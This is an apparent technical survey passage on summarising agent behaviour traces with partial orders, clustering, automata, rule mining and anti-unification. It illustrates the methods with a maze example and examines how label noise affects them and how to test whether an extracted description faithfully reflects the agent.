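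The researchers "glue" the partial orders from the two runs by pooling their constraints and adding any others they imply. In the maze, a run on X, R and D would give X → R → D and a run on K and D would give K → D, which together form the full diagram. Gluing works only if every path in the full diagram breaks into pieces that some run could detect. Runs on {K, X, R} and {K, X, D} would not reveal "R before D", because neither includes both events.

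The skating result is weak evidence about order, though. The researchers fixed most of the order themselves by placing the direction and edge first, then the toe tap, then the landing. The five clusters from the first run differ in which events occur, not in their order, so a program that ignored order could have found them too. Skaters also aren't reinforcement-learning agents, and the researchers again set r from the number of groups they expected.

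### What a partial order leaves out

A description can lose constraints when events repeat. Suppose the maze had two rocks on the way to the door and the player could carry only one explosive at a time. A typical win, leaving out the key, would be XRXRD. Because X and R alternate, neither "X before R" nor "R before X" holds for every occurrence. Only "X before D" and "R before D" remain, and the description no longer shows that each explosion needs an explosive. This problem didn't arise in the two real games because no chosen event occurred twice in a win. Numbering the occurrences (X₁, R₁, X₂, R₂) would restore the missing constraints, but this small example would then already have five events, including D.

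A partial order can't express loops, such as a robot's return from grasping to reaching, because it can't put each of two events before the other.

An event without arrows is also ambiguous. In the coin strategy, neither K nor D has any, although the player collected the key in some of those wins and never opened the door. An event that happened in every episode, but at unpredictable times, could also have no arrows. To distinguish these cases, a reader would need both the diagram and a count of how often each event occurs.

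### Formal concept analysis

Older methods also generalise by finding what a group of examples shares. One of them, *formal concept analysis*, starts from a table of objects and their yes-or-no attributes. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) defines a *formal concept* as a pair (A, B), where B is the set of all attributes that the objects in A share, and A is the set of all objects that have every attribute in B. One concept is more general than another if it covers more objects, which also means it has fewer attributes.

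Traces can serve as the objects, and "before" constraints as the attributes. The maze then has these concepts, along with a trivial one that covers no traces:

| Traces | Shared constraints |
|---|---|
| KXRD, XKRD, XRKD | X before R, X before D, R before D, K before D |
| KXRD, XKRD | the same four, and K before R |
| XKRD, XRKD | the same four, and X before K |
| each trace alone | its complete order |

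KXRD and XRKD don't form a concept of their own, because everything they share also holds for XKRD. The result is a hierarchy with every level of detail, from single traces to the whole strategy. Users don't have to choose r in advance, but they still have to decide which level to read.

The same idea could reduce the computation needed for Hasse clustering. Any partial order in its output must contain every ordering constraint shared by the traces that satisfy it. Otherwise, adding the missing constraints would give a more specific partial order that covers the same traces. The program therefore needs to consider only the shared orders of groups of traces. The second game has seven distinct winning traces, so there are at most 127 candidates, one for each group, instead of 4,231. This limit doesn't depend on the number of events, but it roughly doubles with each additional distinct trace,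 so the method would help less with varied behaviour.

Formal concept analysis can also use failures, which Hasse clustering ignored in both games. Kwuida and Ignatov illustrate this with a table of loan applicants. A set of attributes shared by several good applicants becomes a rule only if no bad applicant has all of them. "High salary" passes this test. An old man with a high salary and only secondary education remains unclassified, because he also matches a rule for bad applicants, "secondary education". In the maze, "X before R" on its own would fail as a rule for winning, since some losing players also fetch the explosive and blow up the rock.

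Formal concept analysis seems to have been applied rarely, if ever, to the traces of reinforcement-learning agents. The method is also hard to scale. Kwuida and Ignatov caution that using it directly on large datasets requires either a modest number of attributes or a table with few filled cells.

### Mining rules from successful episodes

Ghazanfari, Afghah and Taylor (2018), in *Autonomous Extraction of a Hierarchical Structure of Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, applied sequential rule mining to successful trajectories of agents trained by Q-learning, a basic method that estimates action values. They wanted to divide a task into subtasks so that agents could learn it faster.

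The approach comes from the analysis of shopping baskets, where a rule A → B might link bread to butter. Two numbers describe each rule:

- *Support* is the share of all trajectories that contain both A and B.
- *Confidence* is the share of trajectories containing A that also contain B.

The sequential version also requires A to come before B. The program keeps the rules for which both numbers exceed a minimum. It works on the states themselves, so nobody has to write an event alphabet first.

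Ghazanfari and colleagues demonstrate this on a world with 60 states, divided into three areas of 20. To get from one area to the next, the agent has to reach a particular state and take the action "enter". They recorded six successful trajectories with various starting points and goals. Only states 7, 27, 34 and 54 appeared in at least 90% of the trajectories. States 7 and 27 are the two sides of the first entrance, and 34 and 54 are the two sides of the second. The program therefore found two subgoals, entering at state 7 and then entering at state 34. Both trajectories that contain state 12 later reach state 59, so the rule linking those two states has a confidence of 100%, but the program discards it because its support is only two in six.

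The unnecessary key in the coin strategy is the same kind of rule. Among the 51 coin wins, "key, then coin" has a confidence of 100%, because all 11 players who collected the key later collected the coin, but its support is only 22%. The common matrix in effect keeps rules that have 100% confidence, even with almost no support. Plain intersection requires 100% support, so it removes the key.

The next step turns the rules into a tree by reading them backwards. For the rules bcde, dbce and acde, the program starts at e and adds the first rule as the branch e, d, c, b. The second rule shares only e with that branch, so it splits off there. The third shares e, d and c before it splits off. The result is a prefix tree in reverse, which merges shared endings instead of shared beginnings. The maze's three wins would all begin at D, but the tree would still need separate branches for the different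 orders of K, X and R. Ghazanfari and colleagues note that if two orders of a pair are equally frequent, the order doesn't matter. This is a stricter test for ignoring order than the one for partial orders, which leave a pair unordered after a single exception.

In a larger maze of 22 by 22 squares, the agent had to visit seven places in a fixed order and press a key at each. Agents that used the extracted subtasks learned significantly faster than agents trained by ordinary Q-learning. A second version of the task had alternative routes at the first two stages, for which the researchers lowered the minimum support from 0.9 to 0.3. A lower minimum makes sense when there are several strategies, because each appears in only some trajectories. In the coin game, for example, opening the door occurs in 59% of the wins and collecting the coin in 41%.

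A low minimum also admits states that the agent only passes through. In a simulated taxi task, the program correctly found the places where passengers waited, but also picked out squares next to walls and squares on routes that many journeys shared. The researchers suggest pruning these squares or merging neighbouring subgoals. Frequent visits show that a state lies on many successful paths, but not that the agent has to do something there.

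### Generalising the details of an event

All of these methods treat an event as a single symbol. *Anti-unification* can also generalise the details inside an event. Plotkin and Reynolds introduced the technique in 1970, and *Anti-unification and Generalization* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2023) surveys its later development. Anti-unification compares two expressions, keeps the parts that match and replaces the differences with variables, using the same variable wherever the same difference recurs. For example, f(a, g(a, b)) and f(c, g(c, d)) become f(x, g(x, y)). This is their *least general generalisation*, the most specific expression that can produce both originals when its variables are filled in.

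Consider two invented records of an airline's customer-service agent:

- look_up(17), cancel(17)
- look_up(42), cancel(42)

Their least general generalisation is look_up(x), cancel(x), which means that the agent cancels the reservation it looked up. A partial order on the tool names would contain only "look up before cancel", so it would also hold for an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation.

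Anti-unification handles flexible order less well. If each maze trace is an expression with four positions, KXRD and XKRD generalise to "anything, anything, rock, door". Adding XRKD leaves only "anything, anything, anything, door", which also matches RRRD, a trace in which the player blows up the rock three times without fetching the explosive.

A program can ignore the order of events by treating them as an unordered collection, but there may then be more than one least general generalisation. Cerna and Kutsia give an example that amounts to comparing the collections {a, a, b} and {a, b, b}. One least general generalisation is "two of the same thing and one more thing". Another is "an a, a b and one more thing". Each contains information that the other lacks, so neither is more specific. The applications they describe include repairing programs, preventing configuration errors and finding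 duplicated code. Records of tool calls have a similar structure, with a name and arguments, so they may be easier to generalise this way than a robot's joint angles.

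## What noise does to each method

In the maze examples so far, every trace has been an accurate record of sensible play. Real traces contain wrong labels, pointless actions and one-off events, so a method that works on clean traces may fail on real ones.

"Noise" can mean at least four things. A labelling error makes the trace false, as when a camera falsely detects an explosion. A random action did happen but reveals little about what the agent prefers. Agents choose many actions at random while they are learning, which is when Lo and Jafari recorded their traces. An irrelevant detour also happened, and may even be a habit, but it doesn't help the agent win. For example, some players picked up the key on their way to the coin. A rare strategy is a real way of winning that the agent seldom uses.

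A description of how to win the game should leave out errors, random actions and detours but keep rare strategies, while a description of how this agent behaves should keep the detours too. A trace that appears once in a hundred episodes could be any of these four, and its symbols don't show which.

The effect of noise also depends on when it enters. Noise in the traces that a method learns from can change the description itself, while noise in traces that someone later checks against the finished description changes only the result for those traces.

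### One wrong trace in a hundred

Suppose an agent wins the maze 100 times: 60 with KXRD, 32 with XKRD and 8 with XRKD. In one of the 60 KXRD episodes, a labelling error swaps the last two events, so the program receives KXDR, in which the player opens the door with the rock still in the way.

| Description | Effect of the wrong trace |
|---|---|
| Partial order that every trace must satisfy | loses "rock before door", one of its four constraints |
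| Policy graph with one node per event | gains three false arrows, each with a probability of 1% |
| k-Tails with k = 1 | no longer merges KX with XK, because the door now sometimes follows KX |
| Alergia with ε = 0.05 | still merges KX with XK, and gives the door a probability of about 1% after them |

When one trace contains an error, the policy graph and Alergia record the error as a rare event. The strict partial order and k-Tails allow no exceptions, so that one trace changes their structure.

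Clustering might not isolate the wrong trace either. If distance is the number of entries in which two precedence matrices differ, KXDR is as close to KXRD as the genuine win XKRD is.

### Lo and Jafari's corrupted traces

Lo and Jafari tested how noise affects extraction by swapping, deleting or inserting events in 10% of the 125 winning traces from the game with the coin. One trace then had a precedence matrix of all zeros, so they dropped it and kept the other 124.

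Hasse clustering, which searches for the most specific set of partial orders that covers enough traces, returned the same two strategies as on the clean data: X → R → C and X → R → D ← K. Its settings were t = 90 and r = 2. The two ordinary clustering algorithms gave these groups:

| Algorithm | Radius or threshold | Cluster sizes |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 2 | 68, 42, 9 and five single traces |
| DBSCAN | 3 | 123 and 1 |
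| DBSCAN | 4 or more | 124 |
| Agglomerative | 5 | 69, 52 and 3 |
| Agglomerative | 6 or 7 | 69 and 55 |
| Agglomerative | 8 or more | 124 |

Since the game has two strategies, Lo and Jafari examined the settings that gave two clusters. They summarised each cluster with the common matrix:

| Cluster | Constraints in the summary |
|---|---|
| DBSCAN, 123 traces | key before coin, coin before door |
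| DBSCAN, 1 trace | coin before key, coin before rock, key before rock |
| Agglomerative, 69 traces | explosive before door, rock before door |
| Agglomerative, 55 traces | coin before door |

None of these summaries describes a workable strategy. The first isn't even a partial order, because its two constraints together imply "key before door", which it omits. Lo and Jafari conclude that Hasse clustering is more resilient to corrupted data.

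The published definitions and cluster sizes suggest another explanation, though Lo and Jafari didn't test it: the settings gave Hasse clustering a tolerance for errors that the other methods lacked. With t = 90, its two partial orders had to cover only 112 of the 124 traces. Corrupting 10% of the original 125 would have affected 12 or 13 traces, and one of those was missing from the 124, so at most 12 remained. Even if none of these had fitted either strategy, the correct answer would still have covered the required 112.

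With t = 100, the correct answer would have failed. The one trace that DBSCAN separated has the coin first, then the key, then the rock. It fits neither strategy, because both require the explosive before the rock. Hasse clustering was also limited to the true number of strategies, r = 2, so it couldn't use an extra partial order to describe the errors.

The common matrix, by contrast, allows no exceptions among the traces where both events occur. If 1% of traces break a constraint, the chance that it survives in a cluster of 69 is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. The same rule can create a constraint from a single corrupted trace. Collecting the coin or opening the door ends the game, so no real win contains both events. "Coin before door" must therefore come from corrupted traces, and the real wins in the cluster couldn't rule it out.

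The agglomerative clusters themselves look reasonable. Their sizes, 69 and 55, are close to the 74 door wins and 51 coin wins in the clean data. If most of the 69 traces are ordinary door wins, all four constraints of the door strategy hold in most of them, and a summary that allowed some exceptions would have kept all four.

DBSCAN grouped the traces badly at radius 3. Lo and Jafari had set its minimum number of samples to 1, which makes every trace a core point. No trace can then count as noise, and a single corrupted trace can link two groups. For example, deleting the last event from the door win KXRD leaves KXR, which differs in three entries from both KXRD and the coin win KXRC. At radius 3, KXR therefore joins the door wins to the coin wins.

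Raising the minimum wouldn't have prevented this, because KXR would have many neighbours at that radius. But at radius 2, requiring just one neighbour would have turned the five single traces into noise and left clusters of 68, 42 and 9. On the clean data, the same radius gave clusters of 74, 40 and 11, two of which were summarised by the correct strategies. Lo and Jafari don't give the summaries for the corrupted data.

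A fair test would give every method the same allowance for exceptions, the same information about the number of strategies and the same rule for missing events. It would let DBSCAN discard outliers. It would also repeat the corruption many times at several rates, including some above the allowance. Hasse clustering might still perform best, but the published comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the algorithm and how much from the settings.

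### Rare arrows in automata

Cho and colleagues filter their automata by dropping arrows seen only once, unless they are the only way out of a state. In the example with KXDR, the filter removes the false arrow from the explosive to the door. It keeps the other false arrow, from the door to the rock, because no other arrow leaves the door. The automaton then accepts KXRDR, in which the player blows up the rock a second time after winning.

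The filter's limit of one occurrence is the same for datasets of any size. The largest dataset has about 6,700 training traces, so an error that affects one trace in 1,000 would occur about seven times and pass the filter. The smallest has 147, so an equally rare real behaviour would probably not appear at all, and the filter would usually remove it if it did.

Alergia has no such filter. It keeps rare arrows and gives them low probabilities. Its merging test is so loose for rarely visited nodes that a node visited only once passes when compared with any other. Alergia therefore tends to merge stray branches into existing states instead of adding new ones, and it does the same with a real strategy that appears only once.

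The test becomes stricter with more data. On datasets of up to 500 traces, Alergia produced about as many states as Cho and colleagues' own method, and most of its extra states appeared on larger datasets. Some of these extra states may not reflect real differences in behaviour. If a labeller makes a certain mistake more often after one history than after another, Alergia could create separate states for the two histories when it has enough data.

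### How many traces are enough?

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many traces a program needs in order to see every arrow. Suppose that the automaton learned from unlimited data would have r arrows, and that each appears in a random trace with probability at least p. The chance that N independent traces all miss a given arrow is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−Np). The chance of missing at least one of the r arrows is therefore at most r·e^(−Np). To keep this chance below δ, the program needs

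N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, one of the coding-agent datasets, r is 51. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 traces, and the training set had 1,600. Real traces aren't fully independent, which the researchers found raises the number needed by about 11% on average.

However, the proof does not account for the filter, which keeps an arrow only if it occurs at least twice. If no trace contains the same arrow more than once, 693 traces limit the chance of losing an arrow to about 39%, not 5%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 920 traces, which is still well within the training set.

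The formula also covers only missing arrows, not false ones. If an error puts the same false arrow into 1% of traces, that arrow has p = 0.01 too, so it will almost certainly appear at least once in 693 traces. More data therefore fills gaps in the automaton but doesn't remove recurring errors.

### Altering traces after extraction

In another experiment, Cho and colleagues built automata from unaltered traces, changed some of the traces they had held back, and counted how often the automaton got stuck on the result. The ranges cover seven datasets:

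| Change to the trace | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring symbols | 93–100% |
| Insert a symbol | 90–100% |
| Replace a symbol | 77–100% |
| Shuffle the last 30% | 68–100% |
| Delete a symbol | 61–98% |

The differences make sense for an automaton that checks only which symbol follows which. Deleting a symbol from the middle of a trace creates one new pair of neighbours, inserting or replacing one usually creates two, and a swap can create three. The automaton can get stuck at each new pair.

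These figures measure how strict a finished automaton is. They don't show whether the method can extract a good automaton from noisy data, because the noise was added after extraction. Strictness is a disadvantage when labels contain errors. A SWE-agent run has 87 steps on average. If each symbol had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the automaton caught 87% of such errors, as it did in the replacement test, it would reject about half of all ordinary runs.

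In a related test, the researchers replaced 10% of the symbols in each trace. The automata then read only 63% to 82% of a trace on average before getting stuck, which made altered traces easy to tell from unaltered ones (AUROC of at least 0.917). This is useful for detecting unusual behaviour if the labels are reliable.

To test extraction, one would corrupt the training traces, rebuild the automaton, and count the lost and false arrows. A rough calculation suggests that the SWE-agent automaton would do badly. Its training set contains about 139,000 symbols, and replacing 1% of them at random would create up to 2,800 false pairs. The automaton can have only about 600 different arrows, so many false arrows would occur more than once and pass the filter. The resulting automaton would reject much less.

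### Learning from unreliable labels

A learner can account for wrong labels if their error rate is known. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) does this for *reward machines*, automata that describe which events a task rewards. The method was designed for learning tasks, not for describing agents, but it also involves turning faulty traces into an automaton.

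Their test world is an office with 108 squares, where an agent might have to fetch coffee and take it to a desk. A follow-up paper by Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, works through an example in which two squares have a coffee machine. A sensor detects the machine on 99% of visits and stays silent on 99% of visits to other squares. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent has really found it is

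(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

So even this sensor is wrong about a third of the time when it reports coffee, because the agent is usually somewhere without any. The same arithmetic applies to any rare event in an alphabet, whether a sensor or a language model labels it.

The program therefore keeps a probability for each event at each step and draws several possible traces from these probabilities. Each trace that its automaton doesn't explain adds a penalty, which is larger if the trace was drawn repeatedly. The program searches for the automaton with the lowest sum of size and penalties, so it can leave an unlikely trace unexplained if explaining it would make the automaton more complicated.

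In most settings, agents that used the learned automata did about as well as agents with handmade ones. When all three relevant sensors were noisy, Parać and colleagues found that the method was reliable as long as detections were correct at least about 75% of the time. At 50%, it didn't finish within 24 hours. They also tried accepting every detection whose probability exceeded a cut-off. With detections that were 80% certain, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 discarded all of them and the agents learned nothing.

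The 2026 experiments compare the noise-aware method with the subgoal-automaton program of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which assumes that labels are correct. That program did well in the office with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. On the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, it failed to converge under noise. The noise-aware method solved this task with sensors that were 90% reliable but did worse at 80%, mainly because of one difficult set of maps.

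Longer tasks are harder to learn from noisy labels. When labels were 80% reliable, Parac and colleagues found that agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse on four and very badly on five. They explain that error-free traces become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each required event has an independent 80% chance of being labelled correctly, only 33% of successful episodes on a five-place task have all five labels correct, and false detections reduce this further.

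When sensors are noisy, an agent's performance can be a misleading measure of how accurately its automaton describes the task. On the coffee task with several noisy sensors, agents with learned automata outperformed agents with the correct, handmade one, even though the learned automata described the task less accurately. In the correct automaton, small probabilities of a false detection added up over an episode until the program sometimes wrongly treated the task as finished. These probabilities added up more slowly in the learned automata.

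The method assumes that the reliability of the labels is known, that their errors are independent, and that the outcome of each episode is certain. A language model that labels traces may violate the first two assumptions, because its error rate may be unknown and it could easily repeat the same mistake on similar text.

### Errors and rare strategies

Parac and colleagues note that their learner may lose valid but rare behaviours, because rare traces carry small penalties. To reduce this risk, they generate extra examples from the automaton learned so far. This helps the learner retain rare behaviours it has already found, but not discover new ones.

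Hasse clustering has the same problem. In the earlier example, without the labelling error, KXRD and XKRD make up 92 of the 100 wins, and in both of them the key comes before the rock. If the algorithm looks for a single strategy with t = 90, it adds this constraint, because the resulting partial order is more specific and still covers enough traces. The result excludes XRKD, which the agent used in 8% of its wins. A threshold that allows for errors in up to 10% of traces therefore also removes a strategy used in 8% of them. With t = 100, XRKD stays, but one wrong trace is enough to remove "rock before door".

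Repetition can help distinguish errors from strategies, because random errors tend to produce many different traces, while a strategy produces the same few repeatedly. In Lo and Jafari's corrupted data, 12 of the 17 clusters that DBSCAN found at radius 1 contained only one or two traces, and most of these were probably errors. But some errors also repeat. For example, a sensor that sometimes reports the key late would keep turning XKRD into XRKD. To find out whether XRKD is a real strategy, someone would have to check the original trajectories to see when the player picked up the key.

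## Testing whether the abstraction describes the agent

Checking the traces against the original trajectories can show that the traces are accurate, but a description based on accurate traces can still be wrong about the agent. Researchers test descriptions in at least six ways, and each test catches different mistakes.

Suppose a maze agent always collects the nearer object first, then the other object, and then blows up the rock and opens the door. The key happens to lie nearer to the start than the explosive, so the agent wins every recorded episode with KXRD. The table shows how four descriptions of this invented agent would do on five of the tests:

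| Description | Replays new wins | Rejects the 23 other orders | Predicts the next event | Wins when it controls the player | After someone swaps the key and the explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any event at any time | yes | none | never | only by luck | no prediction |
| X → R → D ← K | yes | 21 | the last three | yes | allows either order |
| Always KXRD | yes | all 23 | all four | yes | wrong |
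| Nearer object, other object, rock, door | yes | all 23 | all four | yes | right |

The last two descriptions agree about every recorded episode and differ only when somebody moves the objects.

### Replaying real traces and rejecting false ones

Replay fitness is the weakest test. High fitness on held-out traces means the automaton covers the agent's ordinary episodes, so it supports a claim about the recorded data and similar data. But a one-state automaton that accepts every trace also gets a perfect score.

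Cho and colleagues checked whether a run's replay fitness predicts whether the run fails. It did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. They built their automata from successful and failed runs together, so nearly every run replays to the end. On the help-desk datasets, automata built only from successes had the same structure as those built only from failures.

Features computed from the automaton's states did much better. For each state, the researchers recorded how often a run visited it, how long the messages in that state were, and how often errors occurred there. They also measured how improbable the run's transitions were. A classifier using these features reached AUROCs between 0.703 and 0.941 on nine datasets, with the best result on the telecoms help desk.

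These predictions are useful, but they are weak evidence that the automaton is a good description. Each state stands for the latest event, so "errors in the edit state" are errors during edits, which a program can count without an automaton. On the telecoms data, a small neural network scored 0.962 in cross-validation using only the frequency of each event, the length of the run and how varied its events were. With the automaton's features, it scored 0.969.

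Rejecting false traces is a stronger test because the one-state automaton, which accepts everything, fails it. Cho and colleagues' automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces on the eight datasets of real, labelled runs. This supports the claim that the automata fit the recorded data closely.

However, shuffled traces are easy to reject. In the SWE-agent data, about half the symbols are user messages, and they almost never occur twice in a row. Shuffling a run of 87 steps will almost certainly put two side by side. A two-state automaton that only checked that user and agent alternate would therefore reject nearly every shuffled run, even though it would encode nothing about searching, editing or testing code.

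Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a false trace can replay if it preserves the adjacent pairs of real ones. Such traces are easy to make by cutting two real ones after the same symbol and exchanging the ends. Cutting KXRD and XRKD after the key gives KD and XRKXRD. Every adjacent pair in these occurs in a real win, so the five-state maze automaton accepts both traces, while the seven-state automaton from k-Tails rejects them. An automaton whose states record only the last event will accept every trace made this way, so testing with spliced traces would expose a weakness that shuffling misses. This test works in the maze because we know from the rules that the new traces are impossible. For an unfamiliar agent, a spliced trace might be real behaviour that nobody has recorded yet.

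A description can also be too strict. A list of the recorded traces rejects every false trace but fails to replay most new traces from the agent, so researchers need to report both tests.

### Predicting the next action

A description that predicts the agent's next action supports a claim about the policy, at least in situations like the recorded ones. Written explanations can be tested this way too. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) converts them into rules, so one can measure how often they match the agent's actions. The paper notes that its rules imitate historical data and don't come from trial and error in the environment.

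A poor description can score well if the agent does the same thing most of the time. In Mind2Web, a dataset of web-browsing records, always guessing the most common event is right 80.2% of the time, which is as often as the automaton that Cho and colleagues built.

Some of the correct predictions may not be about the agent. In the retail help-desk data, whenever the agent looks up an order, the next symbol is the tool's reply. The automaton predicts this with 100% confidence, but the agent doesn't choose whether the tool replies. A fairer score would count only the symbols that the agent produces. Even then, some of the agent's actions involve little choice. The partial order in the table predicts three of the maze agent's four events, but not the only one that involves a real choice. Once the agent has the key, the rules leave only one useful order for the other three.

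### Letting the description play

Using the description to choose actions in the game is a harder test than predicting one step at a time, because earlier mistakes affect the situations that follow. A low return shows that the description is incomplete or wrong.

A high return mainly shows that the description contains enough information to do the task. All three orders win the maze, so a program that always plays XRKD wins as often as the agent that always plays KXRD. The policy graph for CartPole had the same problem. It succeeded almost as often as the original agent but moved the cart quite differently. Researchers could learn more by also comparing the traces. In 100 episodes generated from the description, each order of events should appear about as often as in 100 episodes by the agent.

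### Changing the environment

To support a claim about how the policy behaves in new situations, researchers have to create such situations. In the maze, they could swap the key and the explosive, write down what each description predicts, and then run the agent.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, did this for written explanations of agents in Crafter, an open-world game about gathering resources and making tools. They used 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the agent made a pickaxe and not a sword. A language model read each explanation and wrote five predictions, each giving a change to the state and the action the agent should then take. The researchers made each change, ran the policy and counted how many predictions were right.

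| How the explanation was written | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 14% | 0.99 |
| Output of standard explanation tools, with no language model | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model with these tools | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, after the model reviews its own draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| The same, after the model tests its claims on the policy | 46% | 0.97 |

An explanation's fluency did not indicate its accuracy. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped, but testing the draft's claims on the policy did. For example, a draft might say that the agent made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron. If the agent still makes the pickaxe after someone removes the iron, that claim must be dropped. When Kim and colleagues scored the different versions of the same drafts together, tested explanations scored higher than reconsidered ones in 34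 of the 41 scenarios.

The comparison may favour the winning method somewhat. The method checks its claims by changing game states, and the scoring also changes game states, so its explanations may contain the kind of information that the scoring rewards. Kim and colleagues point out that they had no control condition in which another method could query the policy equally often without testing particular claims. They also warn that each explanation is tested on different predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims can get an easier test. A fixed set of changed states, chosen before anyone reads the explanations, would prevent this.

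*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) offers a way to choose the changes. For games with discrete states, it starts from one state and searches for the connected region in which the agent's action stays the same. It also finds the smallest changes that alter the action. States on either side of the region's boundary make good test cases, because an accurate description should predict where the agent's behaviour changes. A bad description can still pass if it happens to be right in every state tested.

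### Planting a strategy in advance

All of these tests can show that a description is wrong, but to confirm that it is right, a researcher needs an agent whose strategy is already known.

Lo and Jafari came close to this, because they knew the winning strategies of their two games in advance. But they had built those strategies into the rules of the games, not into the agent. Kim and colleagues built preferences into their agents by changing the rewards. One agent earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned extra for carrying more items, and another lost reward for attacking monsters. This is closer to the goal, although an agent doesn't always learn the behaviour its reward was meant to encourage.

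In the maze, someone could write one player that always follows the order XRKD and another that chooses at random among XRKD and the two other orders the rules allow. A good method should report a fixed habit for the first player and none for the second. Without the second player, a method that finds habits everywhere would pass the test.

Success on planted strategies shows that a method can work, but not that its description of another agent is correct. Handwritten strategies are usually simpler and more regular than learned ones. Researchers can also adjust a method's settings until it finds the answer they planted, or supply part of the answer themselves, as Lo and Jafari did when they set the maximum number of strategies. Planted behaviour tests only claims about behaviour, because testing claims about mechanism would also require knowing how the network computes its choices.

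### The agent or its surroundings?

A description can be true of an agent but contain almost no information specific to it. In Lo and Jafari's maze, the rules force every constraint in the recovered partial order, so any player who wins would satisfy it, even one who pressed buttons at random until the door opened.

Cho and colleagues had records of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the same help-desk tasks. For each help desk, one automaton replayed the runs of all four models with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of the behaviour more than the language model does.

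That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the automaton had learned from the runs of all four models. A better test is to build an automaton from one model's runs and try it on another's:

| Help desk | Replay fitness, same model | Replay fitness, another model | Failure prediction (AUROC), same model | Failure prediction (AUROC), another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
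| Retail | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecoms | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |

Fitness stays high, so the conclusion mostly holds. Much of the shared structure comes from the rules of the conversation. For instance, only the customer's reply can follow the agent's message to the customer. But each model probably makes a few transitions that the others don't. An automaton built from one model's runs replays new runs by that model perfectly, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain its lower fitness on other models' runs.

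Models could also share every arrow but follow the arrows at different rates. Two customer-service agents might both look up the same reservation repeatedly, but one might do it in 2% of runs and the other in 40%. Cho and colleagues report that the models' transition probabilities differ. The drop in failure prediction is consistent with this, since a classifier that has learned how one model fails is less accurate on another. But the drop is only indirect evidence, because the classifier also uses things like message length, which can vary between models for other reasons.

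To find out what belongs to the agent, one could compare it with other players who also succeed:

1. Collect winning episodes from the agent and from several other players, such as separately trained agents, people and a program that plans the shortest route.
2. Write all the traces in the same event alphabet, and run the same extraction method on an equal number from each player.
3. Set aside whatever appears for every player, since the task probably explains it.
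4. Compare the remaining differences between players with the differences between two batches of the agent's own episodes. Only differences clearly larger than these are likely to be traits of the agent.

Suppose the agent wins 100 times, with KXRD in 60 episodes, XKRD in 32 and XRKD in 8. Another player also wins 100 times but chooses among the three orders at random, using each about 33 times. Both players' wins give the same partial order, but the agent fetches the key first in 60% of its wins and the other player in about 33%. With 100 wins each, such a large gap is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the agent itself seems to favour fetching the key first.

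Even this preference could come from the environment, for example if the key lies close to the start. A program that plans the shortest route might then fetch the key first every time. Compared with that program, the agent is unusual in going for the explosive first in 40% of its wins. The result of the control therefore depends on which other players the agent is compared with, and a report of an agent's habits should name them.

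Written explanations need a similar control. Kim and colleagues also tested their method on models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, such as whether a person will commit another crime. An explanation passed each check if it correctly predicted whether a change to the data would raise or lower the model's estimate, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to the predictive models scored 0.74, while the method that tests its claims scored 0.70. The predictive models had mostly learned what one would expect, so general knowledge was enough to describe them. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the predictive models. On the crime data, that feature was the number of prior crimes, and without it the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

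Descriptions of the environment can still be useful. Cho and colleagues count it as an advantage that one automaton can monitor several language models without being rebuilt. But a developer who wants to know why one agent fails more often than another needs to know how the two differ.

### A formal definition

Research on automated planning has a precise definition of a faithful abstraction, which separates the agent from its surroundings in a similar way. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, start by sorting the states of a problem into groups. There is an abstract transition from one group to another if at least one state in the first group has a real transition to a state in the second. The abstraction is *faithful* if it meets two conditions:

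- If state s has a transition to s′, then every state t in the same group as s has a transition to some state t′ in the same group as s′.
- If one state in a group is a goal state, all of them are.

Drexler and colleagues prove that if every move the abstraction shows for a group is possible from every state in that group, then any path through the abstraction matches a real path from every state in the path's first group.

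If each completed event counts as one transition, the five-node maze graph fails this test because only some of the players in node K can follow the arrow to the door. The seven-state automaton passes because it puts the players who can and the players who can't in separate states.

A faithful abstraction can be far smaller than the original problem. In an example from Drexler and colleagues, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. States can be grouped by the robot's location and the number of balls in each room and in the grippers, because it doesn't matter which ball is where. With 10 balls, this gives 60 groups. The original problem has 2,048 states with the grippers empty, and many more with the robot holding something.

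This definition concerns the moves that are possible, not the ones the agent chooses. An abstraction can therefore be faithful to the task but leave out how the agent behaves, as Lo and Jafari's partial order does. Drexler and colleagues add a separate condition that the policy be *uniform*, meaning that it allows either all the transitions from one group to another or none of them. If the abstraction is faithful and the policy is uniform, the policy solves the original problems exactly when it solves the abstract ones.

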